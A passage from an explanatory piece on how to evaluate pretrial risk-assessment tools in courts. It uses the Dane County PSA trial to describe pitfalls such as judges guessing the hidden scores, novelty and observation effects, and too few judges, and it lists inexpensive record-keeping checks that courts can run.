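If judges learn or guess the hidden advice, the tool will look less influential than it is. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing what the hidden scores would have been. When this happens, decisions in the group with hidden advice drift toward that advice. If agreement with the advice rises from 62% to 68% in that group while staying at 70% in the other, judges have probably learned the scoring or somebody is telling them the results. Giving judges a summary of the record in every case makes the scores easier to guess, but it helps separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the advice.

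The gap between the groups also shrinks when a novelty effect wears off. Agreement with the advice falls in the cases where judges see it, say from 70% to 64%, and stays at 62% in the others. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia appeared to use their risk scores less over time, so a six-month trial could badly mislead a court about the next ten years. The researchers should report the effect for each quarter as well as the average.

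Judges who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual, with or without advice. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, but it would describe unusually careful judges. One warning sign is a sudden change in the hidden group between the months before the trial and its start, particularly if hearings also get longer. The effect is probably stronger in part two, where judges know that the whole exercise is a study.

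Researchers with thousands of cases can easily overlook that they have too few judges. Hanson heard most of the cases in the Dane County trial, so it gives good evidence about him but little about how other judges would respond. Researchers can check for this problem by recalculating the result with each judge left out in turn. A result that disappears when one judge is left out is evidence about that judge rather than about judges in general.

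The last failure is using disparity as the only outcome. In the interim data from Dane County, the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the PSA, a change Greiner and colleagues describe as strong and statistically significant. A court that measured only how much decisions varied would have called the tool a success, although the trial detected no benefit to defendants or public safety.

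### What a court can learn without a trial

A court with no research budget can still keep good records. For each case, it should save the advice exactly as the judge saw it, the inputs, the version of the tool, when the judge opened the advice, the sentence and any reason she gave. It should also use the same identifier for each person or case in every database. Dane County's databases had no shared identifier, so staff had to match people by details such as name and date of birth. The court should note the dates of other reforms too. Dane County changed its drug testing rules and text reminder system during the trial, so anyone who simply compared the years before and after the PSA might have credited the tool with the effects of those changes.

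Court staff can use these records for several inexpensive checks. Each quarter, they can recalculate 100 recommendations and see whether judges caught any errors. If the tool has a cutoff, they can compare sentences in cases just above and just below it, as researchers did in Virginia. They can also ask judges to enter a provisional sentence before opening the advice. If judges then change 60 of 500 sentences, 50 of them toward the advice, the tool has probably influenced some of those changes, although judges might have reconsidered a few anyway. Reading those 50 files would show whether the judges had overlooked something or abandoned a good reason for their provisional sentence.

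If the court can't train everyone at once, it can draw lots to decide which courtrooms get the tool first. In the others, it can calculate the advice without showing it to the judges until their turn comes. With only a few courtrooms, the result will be rough, but it will be more informative than if the most enthusiastic judges went first.

Asking judges whether the tool helps is a poor substitute for measuring its effects, although it costs less. Hanson believed that the PSA had improved his decisions. Three weeks before the randomisation ended, Greiner asked him what he would say if it turned out to have had no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he replied. Griffin and colleagues later reported that it had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.
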